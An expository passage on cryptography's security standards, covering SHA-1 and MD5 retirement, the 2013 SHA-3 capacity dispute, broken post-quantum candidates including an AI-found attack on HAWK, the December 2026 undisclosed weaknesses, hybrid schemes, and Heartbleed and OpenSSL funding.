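| 2030 | | Withdrawal complete by December 31 |

The operation counts are only roughly comparable. Leurent and Peyrin note that an attack that takes as long as 2^61 SHA-1 computations on an ordinary processor takes as long as 2^64.7 on a graphics card, because graphics cards compute plain SHA-1 especially fast.

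NIST told agencies to move away from SHA-1 for signatures eleven years before anyone produced a collision. Yet it will have taken NIST 25 years to retire the function completely.

### MD5 and the Flame malware

In December 2008, four years after Wang's first MD5 collisions, a team that included Stevens used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to compute a chosen-prefix collision between an ordinary website certificate and one that made its holder a certificate authority. The team bought the website certificate from a commercial authority that still signed with MD5. Its signature was also valid for the other certificate, so the team could have vouched for any website. The attack required predicting the serial number and issue time that the authority would put in the certificate, so unpredictable serial numbers would have stopped it even with MD5 in place.

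Commercial authorities abandoned MD5 soon afterwards, but one Microsoft service kept using it in certificates for software that managed remote-desktop licences. Windows also accepted those certificates as proof that a program came from Microsoft. In 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, espionage malware that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate. An infected computer could then offer Flame to others on its local network as a Windows update, and they would install it. Stevens examined the certificate and found evidence of an unpublished kind of chosen-prefix attack, so Flame's makers evidently had skilled cryptographers. Microsoft revoked the certificates that June.

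Cryptographers had publicly demonstrated forged MD5 certificates more than three years earlier, so this was foreseeable without new mathematics. The failure lay in the system around MD5, where one service still used it and Windows trusted that service too widely. An assessment of the expected loss might easily have missed the danger, because a breach of a licensing service looked minor, but the service's certificates could also give access to the update mechanism of every Windows computer.

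### Why removal takes so long

*The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) observes that many companies kept SHA-1 after 2005 because a real collision seemed out of reach. Leurent and Peyrin add that ordinary collisions are hard to turn into attacks on a protocol, and that migration is expensive. Both ends of a connection have to change, since a website that drops SHA-1 loses visitors with old browsers, and a browser that drops it can no longer open old websites. If both still accept SHA-1 as a fallback, an attacker who controls the line between them may be able to force them to use it. Even when only a few percent of connections need SHA-1, supporting it can therefore endanger the rest.

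NIST manages the change by assigning each algorithm a status. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft of the agency's guidance, define three grades below "acceptable":

- deprecated, when people may still use the algorithm but the owner of the data must examine the risk and decide;
- disallowed, when they may no longer use it for the stated purpose;
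- legacy use, when they may use it only on data that already has its protection, for example to check an old signature.

Once cryptographers deprecate a hash function, the people who run systems must decide whether to keep using it by weighing the cost of migrating against the chance of an attack and the damage it would do, much as Lampson recommended for other security problems. Even for legacy use, software should by default treat data with an old SHA-1 signature as no more trustworthy than unsigned data.

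SHA-1 currently falls into all three categories. The draft disallows it for making signatures, permits it for checking old ones, and deprecates it for other protective uses until the end of 2030, after which it disallows those too. These other uses include message authentication codes, which combine a message with a secret key to show that nobody has altered it. Collision attacks do not directly threaten them, and nobody could find preimages for full SHA-1. The slides *Practical Free-Start Collision Attacks on 76-step SHA-1* report that the best preimage attack in 2015 was theoretical and reached 62 of the 80 steps. NIST is thus retiring SHA-1 even from uses it can apparently still serve. This standard is near-absolute, but it gives vendors enough time to redesign their products. After 2030, NIST will move any validated cryptographic product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm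 to a historical list.

In November 2026, NIST said that its next guidelines for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, would deprecate or disallow the remaining SHA-1 options in version 1.2. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plans for a larger migration, to post-quantum schemes.

### A replacement that nobody urgently needed

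Wang's attacks cast doubt on SHA-2 as well. Nobody had successfully attacked SHA-2, which NSA designers had published in 2001, but few people used it, and SHA-1 had also looked strong. Encouraged by the success of the AES competition, NIST opened one for SHA-3 in November 2007. It received 64 submissions, 51 of them complete, and by Kelsey's account cryptographers broke or seriously damaged many of them in the first round. NIST cut the field to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010. In October 2012 it chose Keccak, designed by Joan Daemen, who had also co-designed AES, and three colleagues.

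Nobody had broken any of the five finalists. Keccak had one of the two best security margins, did very well in hardware and worked quite differently from SHA-2, so a technique that broke one would be less likely to break the other. The Keccak Team's *Keccak parameter changes for round 2* records that the designers raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 in 2009, though Aumasson thinks ten would be enough.

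SHA-2 had meanwhile held up against attack, and NIST told agencies in 2012 that they did not need to move away from it. If an agency ever has to abandon SHA-2, it can switch to SHA-3, which is already a standard. NIST had declined to name such a backup for AES, and MD5 had no comparable replacement ready in 1996 or 2004.

### The 2013 dispute over capacity

Keccak has an internal state of 1,600 bits. Each block of the message directly changes one part of the state, and then 24 rounds scramble the whole state. The other part, which the message never changes directly, is c bits long and is called the capacity. A larger capacity makes attacks harder but leaves less room for each block, so long files take more runs of the 24 rounds.

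Kelsey (2013), in *please dont weaken pre-image resistance of SHA3*, explained that an attacker who works on the internal state can find a preimage or a collision with about 2^(c/2) operations, where c is the capacity in bits, whatever the length of the hash. The competition rules required n bits of preimage resistance for an n-bit hash, as in SHA-2, so Keccak's designers set c to 2n. In 2013, after discussions with them, NIST proposed only two capacities, 256 and 512 bits.

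| Function | Submitted capacity | Preimage work | Proposed capacity | Preimage work | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 448 | 2^224 | 256 | 2^128 | 17% |
| SHA3-256 | 512 | 2^256 | 256 | 2^128 | 24% |
| SHA3-384 | 768 | 2^384 | 512 | 2^256 | 31% |
| SHA3-512 | 1,024 | 2^512 | 512 | 2^256 | 89% |

A smaller capacity makes hashing faster because it leaves more room for the message. Reducing the capacity from 512 bits to 256 lets each run of the rounds take in 1,344 bits of the message instead of 1,088 (1,600 − 512), or 24 percent more. Collision resistance would have stayed the same, because an n-bit fingerprint already limits it to n/2 bits.

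The designers defended the plan in *Yes, this is Keccak!* (Keccak Team, 2013). They saw little point in slowing SHA3-256 down to make finding preimages take more than 2^128 work, because an attacker who can do that much work can already find collisions in any 256-bit hash function. They called 128 bits "rock-solid" and security levels above 256 bits meaningless. In their view, the safety margin came from the number of rounds rather than extra capacity, and attacks had reached only four or five of the 24 rounds. Kelsey added that, for capacity c, anything an attacker could do to SHA-3 with much less than 2^(c/2) work would also work against any other function with fingerprints of the same length.

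Critics replied that SHA3-256 was supposed to be a direct replacement for SHA-256. Engineers who swapped one for the other would expect 256 bits of preimage resistance and get 128. Kelsey confirmed that they could get the full 256 bits by using SHA3-512 and cutting its fingerprint in half, but they would have to know to do this. The security researcher Marsh Ray, quoted in Slashdot's *Did NIST Cripple SHA-3?*, complained of a "huge reduction in the internal strength" of Keccak.

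Some also feared that an attacker who needed to match any one of 2^40 fingerprints would need 2^40 times fewer guesses, reducing 2^128 to 2^88. Keccak's designers answered that this saving applies to guessing fingerprints, not to their 128-bit security level. With 256-bit fingerprints, guessing would still take about 2^216 attempts. The 2^128 attack works on the internal state, and extra targets do not reduce the work it requires.

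Much of the opposition was about trust rather than arithmetic. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden had indicated that the NSA planted a weakness in Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had standardised. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2013), a co-designer of BLAKE2, did not suspect a plot and expected the smaller capacity to be safe, but argued in *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3* that a standard must also have people's confidence, and that NIST might already have lost if it had to persuade them that there was no back door. Wilcox-O'Hearn suggested standardising the version that cryptographers had studied and offering faster ones separately. Daemen replied that the capacity had been adjustable in the original submission. He added that the team had once considered a version with only 12 rounds but dropped it because it might have sent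 the wrong message.

In *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (2013), Schneier thought that NIST had acted in good faith and found a better balance of security and speed, but he worried that nobody would use the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green commented on the post that no one had named a likely scenario in which the lower preimage resistance would matter.

NIST backed down from its proposed change at the start of November. Christian Heimes, who maintained Python's SHA-3 code, had been preparing to remove it from the next release in case the standard changed. In *The new SHA-3 is the old SHA-3*, he told other developers that the code could stay. The final standard, published in 2015, used the submitted capacities for all four functions.

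The supporters of the change had the better technical case. Nobody can perform 2^128 operations, and the critics never described an attack that the larger capacity would prevent. But giving way did little harm to most users. SHA3-256 runs about 19 percent slower than it would have under NIST's proposal, and a hash standard that many people distrust is less useful even to those who trust it, since both ends of a connection must accept it. The slowdown was greater for SHA3-512, which runs at little more than half the speed that NIST had proposed. Bernstein calls its 2^512 preimage target useless and blames it for slowing the adoption of SHA-3. NIST did keep the smaller capacities for two additional functions with adjustable output, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, so anyone who agrees with Bernstein can use those.

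## Public-key schemes: where extra margin is expensive and assumptions can fail

Public-key schemes let people who have never met agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. The bank's certificate and the start of every secure web connection depend on them. Their designers usually need a mathematical problem with enough structure that the holder of a private key can solve it, but attackers can study that structure too.

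### Why a public key needs structure

Anyone who can encrypt with AES can also decrypt, because both use the same key. A public-key scheme has to let everybody compute in one direction while allowing only someone with an extra piece of information, called a trapdoor, to reverse the computation.

RSA, which dates from 1977, gets its trapdoor from multiplication. Suppose a certificate authority picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with the exponent 3. It also needs a private exponent, which is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. The number 27 works, since 3 × 27 = 81. To sign the fingerprint 13, the authority raises it to the 27th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55:

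13^27 mod 55 = 7.

Anyone can check this signature by computing 7^3 = 343 and confirming that it leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. A forger needs the number 27, and the obvious way to get it is to split 55 into 5 and 11. That is easy here, but after decades of searching, nobody has published an efficient way to do it on an ordinary computer when each prime has hundreds of digits. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, so RSA rests on a hardness assumption.

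The mathematical structure that gives RSA its trapdoor also helps attackers. The number field sieve, the best published factoring method, uses it to collect millions of small relations between numbers and combine them to find the factors, instead of trying possible factors one by one. A cipher's designers can respond to an exploitable pattern by changing a table or adding a round, but RSA's designers can't remove the structure of multiplication, because the key's owner needs it too.

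Signature schemes can be built without a structured problem. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, relies only on a hash function, but its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Cryptographers know of no practical key-agreement scheme that avoids a structured problem.

### What more margin costs

NIST's guidance on key management lists the key length each kind of scheme needs for a given security level. The work columns below are based on those lengths (for AES, on the number of rounds) and scaled so that the 128-bit level equals 1.

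| Security level | RSA key | RSA private-key work | Elliptic-curve key | Elliptic-curve work | AES work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | 1 | 256 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 192 bits | 7,680 bits | 15.6 | 384 bits | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 256 bits | 15,360 bits | 125 | 512 bits | 8 | 1.4 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the RSA key becomes five times as long. With schoolbook arithmetic, multiplying two numbers five times as long takes 5^2 = 25 times the work. The private exponent is also five times as long, so signing takes five times as many multiplications, and the total is

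25 × 5 = 125.

A server that needs two milliseconds for a 3,072-bit signature would need a quarter of a second for a 15,360-bit one, so each core could sign four times a second instead of 500. Faster methods of multiplying long numbers can roughly halve this 125-fold increase, but it would still be far larger than the 40 percent increase for AES.

A symmetric cipher needs one more bit of key for each extra bit of security. RSA needs an average of 96 more, because lengthening its key from 3,072 to 15,360 bits adds only 128 bits of security. RSA users therefore have a reason to follow Lampson and choose only as much security as they need, instead of the maximum that Blaze and colleagues advised for symmetric ciphers.

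Elliptic-curve schemes need much smaller keys than schemes based on factoring. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times, using the curve's rule for adding points. For a well-chosen curve, the best published way to recover k looks for a matching pair among computed points, much as a hash-collision search does among hashes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, so a 256-bit curve offers about 128 bits of security. Keys this small are secure only if nobody finds a shortcut like the one for factoring. BN256, the curve that Cloudflare and Zcash abandoned, lost about 28 bits of security to a relative of the number field sieve.

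A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, and no practical key length would prevent this. NIST therefore invited proposals for post-quantum schemes in 2016. In 2024 it standardised ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures.

### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE was a candidate key-agreement scheme whose public keys took only 330 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM. Each party's secret was a chain of maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each party also had to publish where its maps sent certain points, so that the other could finish the calculation. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of review on July 5, 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used those extra points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the key. Their attack broke the smallest version in about an hour on ordinary hardware, and the largest, which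 was meant to match AES-256, in less than a day. Longer keys would not have made the scheme secure, because the attack's running time grew too slowly with key length.

HAWK, a candidate in NIST's later search for additional signature schemes, failed less completely. By 2026 it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. It uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a disguised version of the ordinary grid of whole-number points, and the private key makes it possible to recover the original.

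Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found one after about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000 in spending. One copy of the model dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The employee in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice.

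The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. That is about 67 million times faster, and the attack runs in a few hours. It was much easier to check than the same model's attack on seven-round AES, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the key. The sizes meant for real use are still impractical to attack, but they have lost about half their bits of security.

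HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but they would gain little by it, as the published sizes of HAWK and its rivals (in bytes) show.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512, before the attack | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 |
| HAWK-1024, needed for similar security after it | 2,440 | 1,221 | 3,661 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
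| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |

HAWK-512 was about as compact as FN-DSA, another lattice scheme that NIST had chosen to standardise. It was also easier to implement safely, because signing needed only whole-number arithmetic. HAWK-1024 is more than twice the size of FN-DSA-512 and only slightly smaller than ML-DSA-44, which is already a standard and has been studied far more.

### Structured lattices

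The HAWK attack does not affect ML-KEM or ML-DSA, which depend on different lattice problems. But both use lattices with extra algebraic structure because it makes keys much shorter. FrodoKEM, which lacks this structure, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the lattice structure. The company had shared it two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, who reported their findings in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA, so older attacks are still much better. Its advantage appears only as the structured blocks of the lattice get larger. Both standards keep each block at size 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more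 blocks.

The algorithm does not break either standard, but it weakens the assumption behind them, because larger blocks would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether it will reach the sizes in use. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys or algorithms in a hurry was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

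### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a more serious warning about different schemes. They said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

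On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a program will not remove them. The companies said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm, gave no estimate of the work an attack would take, and declined to publish their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

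The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to look for several unapproved algorithms, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger standard curves. It also suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might serve as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this advice that 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautioned that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one off its list doesn't mean that it is insecure.

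Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him that P-256, the most widely used of these curves, was broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that he also noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. An attack on P-256 taking 2^120 operations would count as a break, but only one nearer 2^70 would put users in danger. The official assurances suggest that nobody can yet carry out an attack with modest resources. Anthropic and OpenAI are nevertheless compressing several years of migration into a few months, so they presumably expect either a serious attack or rapid improvement on a weak one.

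Some of the work that might settle the question has reportedly stopped. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story of December 7, cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The sources also said the agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and insist on seeing significant results first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

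Keeping an attack secret for a while gives people time to replace the weak scheme. But cryptographers trust AES because anybody could attack it and publish the result. If the NSA sees every finding first, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether attacks on a scheme have failed or someone has withheld a successful one. Intercepting communications is also part of the agency's job, and after the Dual EC affair many cryptographers will not trust its assurances.

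### How the migration dates moved

The US government had already brought some deadlines forward in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the move to post-quantum cryptography.

| Who | What has to change | By |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
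| US agencies, most important systems | Key agreement | 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Signatures | 2031 |
| US agencies, everything else | All public-key schemes | 2035 |

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) is the source for the federal dates. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says more simply that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030, which fits only the date for key agreement on important systems. Only the AI companies' own target, among the dates in the table, changed because of the December discoveries. Geo News reports that Google and Mozilla have since said they will move faster too. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian says NIST will soon publish an earlier timetable for withdrawing the old schemes.

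Key agreement comes first because an eavesdropper can record a connection today and decrypt it years later. If a hospital switches in 2030 but must keep its records private for 20 years, the old scheme has to resist attack until 2050 to protect the last records sent under it. A forger, by contrast, gains little from breaking an old signature scheme once everyone has stopped accepting it.

SHA-1 was retired too slowly, but rushing a replacement is also dangerous. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K repairs, the worldwide effort to stop computers from misreading the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A botched change can take down a hospital or an airline immediately, while attackers may not yet be able to exploit the weakness it was meant to fix.

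### Hybrid schemes

A hybrid scheme lets people adopt post-quantum cryptography without relying on it alone. In the version that many browsers now use, the browser and server agree on one secret using the elliptic curve X25519 and another using ML-KEM. They then combine the two secrets into a single key, so an eavesdropper has to break both schemes to get it. For signatures, the sender signs with a classical scheme and a post-quantum one, and the recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid.

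Most of the extra data comes from the post-quantum half. X25519 sends 32 bytes in each direction. ML-KEM-768, the usual choice, sends 1,184 bytes one way and 1,088 the other, so the whole exchange grows from 64 bytes to 2,336. Keeping X25519 alongside ML-KEM therefore adds only 64 bytes, or less than 3 percent. The additional calculation takes well under a millisecond on a laptop. The engineering is a larger burden, because programmers have to maintain two schemes and eventually remove one.

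In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of X25519 and SIKE on real web connections. SIKE was broken three years later, but anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break X25519 to read it. If Valsorda's inference is right, X25519 is now much weaker than it seemed, and the traffic may eventually become readable.

If each half of a hybrid had a 5 percent chance of failing over 20 years, and the failures were independent, both would fail with a probability of

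0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

Real failures are not that independent, since the same AI models can attack both problems. A quantum computer would also break the X25519 half, leaving only the lattice half. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations. Pairing ML-KEM with HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, would be more durable because no known quantum attack breaks either one. HQC would add more than six kilobytes to each connection.

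### Do these failures refute the standard?

SIKE and HAWK both passed years of expert review before anyone found their flaws, and the December discoveries concern schemes that people rely on every day. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that cryptographers' near-absolute standard is imaginary. The usual reply is that public review is meant to find such flaws, and that each failure shows cryptographers enforcing the standard.

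HAWK supports the reply well. Nobody could attack the sizes meant for real use, and a company that ran its servers by Lampson's rule might have accepted the remaining risk. Cryptographers still treated the loss of half the security as a serious failure, and HAWK now has little chance of becoming a standard.

Years of failed attacks are weaker evidence of security for a structured problem than for a cipher. Attacks on AES have improved gradually, but a single paper completely broke SIKE, which had no known weakness until then. SIKE's central idea had been public since 2011, and the theorem used to break it was 25 years old. Review caught the flaw before standardisation, but only weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE in July 2022. If NIST had standardised it then, users would have learned of the flaw afterwards.

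The December discoveries show that standards in use can fail too, and it is hard to call them a success for review when the public doesn't know what failed. Agencies and companies have begun to abandon the old schemes without waiting for a practical attack, as the near-absolute standard requires. That standard is only a test for when to reject a scheme, so a public-key scheme that experts accept may still fail later, as the sceptic says. Users therefore need a replacement ready. NIST did not name one for AES, but in 2025 it chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, less than a year after ML-KEM became a standard.

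## OpenSSL: sound ciphers inside ordinary software

Ciphers must be turned into code before they can protect anything, and most programmers leave that work to a cryptographic library, a collection of ready-made code. The most popular is OpenSSL, a free library dating from 1998. It contains AES, SHA-2, RSA and many other primitives, along with the code needed to run TLS connections, read certificates and work on many kinds of computer. In 2014, a mistake in the TLS code let strangers read secrets from the memory of many of the web's encrypted sites without breaking a cipher.

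### Heartbleed

TLS has an optional feature named Heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other returns it to show that the connection is still alive. The message contains, in order, one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of the text to return, the text itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

Suppose a browser sends the word "hello" and states its length as 5. The server copies those five bytes and returns them. An attacker could send the same word but state its length as 65,535. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the size of the message it had received, so it returned about 64 kilobytes, made up of "hello" and whatever came next in the server's memory.

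NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* gives the missing check:

1 + 2 + stated length + 16 ≤ size of the message received.

For the honest message, both sides equal 24. The attacker's message is also 24 bytes long, but the left side is 65,554, so the server should have discarded it. The patch added this check.

The same memory held the server's private key, the keys of current connections and users' passwords, as Matthew Green explained in *attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2014). An attacker who found the private key could impersonate the site. Stronger encryption would not have helped, because using AES-256 instead of AES-128 only meant that the attacker had to read 32 bytes of key instead of 16.

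Most websites did not need Heartbeat. It was meant for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that have no other way to tell whether the far end is still there. Ordinary web connections could already check this. Yet administrators could not turn Heartbeat off in a settings file and had to rebuild OpenSSL without it. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55 percent of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100.

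OpenSSL published the patch on April 7, 2014, two years after the faulty version came out. Traffic records from four networks showed no attacks before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it. All of the 500 most popular sites were safe within 48 hours. Replacing keys that might have leaked took much longer. Dumitraș and colleagues (2014) found that after three weeks, the owners of more than 73 percent of vulnerable certificates had not obtained new ones. Some of those who did kept the old private key, so the new certificate gave no protection.

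### Mistaking the cipher for the system

Eighteen years earlier, *Afterword* (Blaze, 1996), the closing essay of Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, had warned against judging a system by its cipher. Matt Blaze wrote that a dangerous thing about cryptology is that "you can almost measure it". Nobody has a similar number for bugs, careless users or bribed employees, so a cipher's security level can be mistaken for the security of the whole system. When Blaze asked an acquaintance at the NSA whether the government could crack DES, the acquaintance joked that real systems were so insecure that it never needed to.

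Blaze also observed that a good cipher is much harder to break than to use, and that almost nothing else in computer security gives defenders such an advantage. All ten threats on his list, from buggy software to weak passwords, were easier to exploit than to prevent.

*Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (Schneier, 1998) describes flaws found over years of breaking commercial products, mostly without attacking their algorithms. One product left the password in memory after the password window closed. Others encrypted a file but left a readable copy in a temporary folder, or encrypted the same data twice, once with a strong key and once with a weak one. Some had been repaired but still accepted the old, insecure version of a protocol, so attackers could force them to fall back to it, as with SHA-1.

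A primitive can be mathematically sound and still be used insecurely. In the *Inside Risks* column of Communications of the ACM, Schneier described an attack on messages signed with RSA in a common format. The attack exploited the way some programs used RSA and did not depend on any advance in factoring large numbers.

### What goes wrong in cryptographic libraries

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) covers the 312 vulnerabilities that a public US database recorded in eight cryptographic libraries from 2010 to 2020, including 153 in OpenSSL. Among those with a recorded cause, 37.2 percent were memory-handling errors, like Heartbleed, and 27.2 percent were cryptographic. The cryptographic group includes weak random numbers and obsolete algorithms left switched on, so it isn't a count of broken ciphers. Of the 99 vulnerabilities that a newer scoring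 system rated high or critical, only 11 were cryptographic.

*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), a revised study by the same researchers, covered more libraries. It found that memory errors caused or worsened 48.4 percent of vulnerabilities in libraries written in C and C++, where the programmer must manage memory. Across all libraries, 27.5 percent of vulnerabilities were cryptographic mistakes and another 19.4 percent were side channels, such as the timing leak in AES software.

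Both studies count flaws inside libraries, but programmers can also misuse a library that works. Lazar, Chen and colleagues, in *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014), examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities and traced 83 percent to applications that misused a library and only 17 percent to the libraries themselves.

The amount of code matters too. According to the 2021 study, programmers introduced about one known vulnerability for every thousand lines they added to OpenSSL, roughly three times the rate for the Ubuntu version of Linux. Part of the gap may be because people examined OpenSSL more closely, especially after Heartbleed. The study also reports a strong correlation between the size of a release and its number of flaws, but that correlation is based on four releases, and the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.4, not the stated 0.8.

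Better evidence comes from two groups that copied OpenSSL after Heartbleed and cut it down. The OpenBSD project removed 22 percent of the code to make LibreSSL. Google removed about 70 percent to make BoringSSL, keeping little beyond what its browser and phones needed. OpenSSL then contained 59 flaws that were found only later. LibreSSL's cuts had eliminated 15 of them (25 percent), and BoringSSL's had eliminated 24 (41 percent). Removing code clearly helped, but the roughly 30 percent that BoringSSL kept held 35 of the 59 flaws, perhaps because researchers look hardest at the code that people use most.

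### Why the library kept growing

OpenSSL had 269,179 lines of C and C++ code on the day Heartbleed was announced, excluding comments and blank lines. Much of it supported old protocols and machines. ACM Queue criticized it for still supporting 16-bit Windows and VMS, an operating system from the 1970s. Each of these features had presumably been useful to somebody, and removing one could cut off the people who still relied on it, as websites found when they tried to drop SHA-1. Changing requirements also add code, because a library that adds post-quantum schemes has to keep the older ones until nearly everyone has moved.

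Each new feature may also interact with all the existing ones. Among n components there are

n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

so 10 components make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780. If users can switch each component on or off, there are 2^n possible configurations. With 20 components, that is 1,048,576, and one more component doubles it. In a key, this doubling helps the defender. In a program, it helps the attacker, who needs only one configuration that fails, while the defender has to worry about all of them.

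Most pairs of components never affect each other, and good programmers try to keep it that way. The number of known flaws in OpenSSL has not grown nearly as fast as the number of component pairs. But harmful interactions are hard to foresee. Blaze's example was an obscure feature of the mail program sendmail that helped the first large internet worm to spread. Schneier's company showed that for any secure protocol, it could design another secure protocol that would break the first if both used the same keys on the same device, a flaw that testing each protocol alone would miss.

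### Who pays for security

Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its total income, mostly from contract work, had never reached $1 million in a year. Only one programmer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six such programmers. ACM Queue estimated that the donations would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year.

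That calculation leaves out the contracts, but they did little for security. Customers paid for new features or for versions that suited their own equipment, and very few paid for review or cleanup of the existing code. About $100,000 of contract work was waiting because nobody had time to do it. An experienced programmer had written the Heartbeat code, and the team had reviewed it without noticing the error. Marquess wondered why such mistakes did not happen more often.

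NIST spent the equivalent of $127 million on AES and gave the result to everyone. OpenSSL was just as widely shared, but each company that depended on it could leave the cost of reviewing it to someone else. A bank that paid for a thorough review would also have protected its competitors for free.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had explained this kind of failure in 2001. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. When customers in the United States disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they lost money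 when their systems failed. In *The Threat*, Anderson wrote that systems fail when one party guards them and another suffers the loss.

Deadlines make the incentives worse. Software often becomes more useful as more people use it, so the first product to attract many users may win the whole market. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for a seller in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also annoy the outside developers whose programs attract customers.

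Buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson compared them with people shopping for used cars when half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who can't tell which are which will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on careful code faces the same problem as the owners of good cars. It can advertise a 256-bit key, but customers have no similar number for the quality of the code around it.

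Lampson's rule of weighing cost against risk works only if whoever decides also bears the loss. After Heartbleed, companies did contribute to a common fund that paid two maintainers, Henson and Andy Polyakov. According to the Linux Foundation's *answering the call for werner kochs everywhere*, the fund also enabled the OpenSSL team to hold its first meeting in 15 years.

### Finding bugs in bulk

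Finding unknown bugs in OpenSSL took so many hours of skilled work that most remained in the code, even without a policy of tolerating them. In the 2021 study, the median flaw in three libraries remained in released versions for more than four years before a patch appeared.

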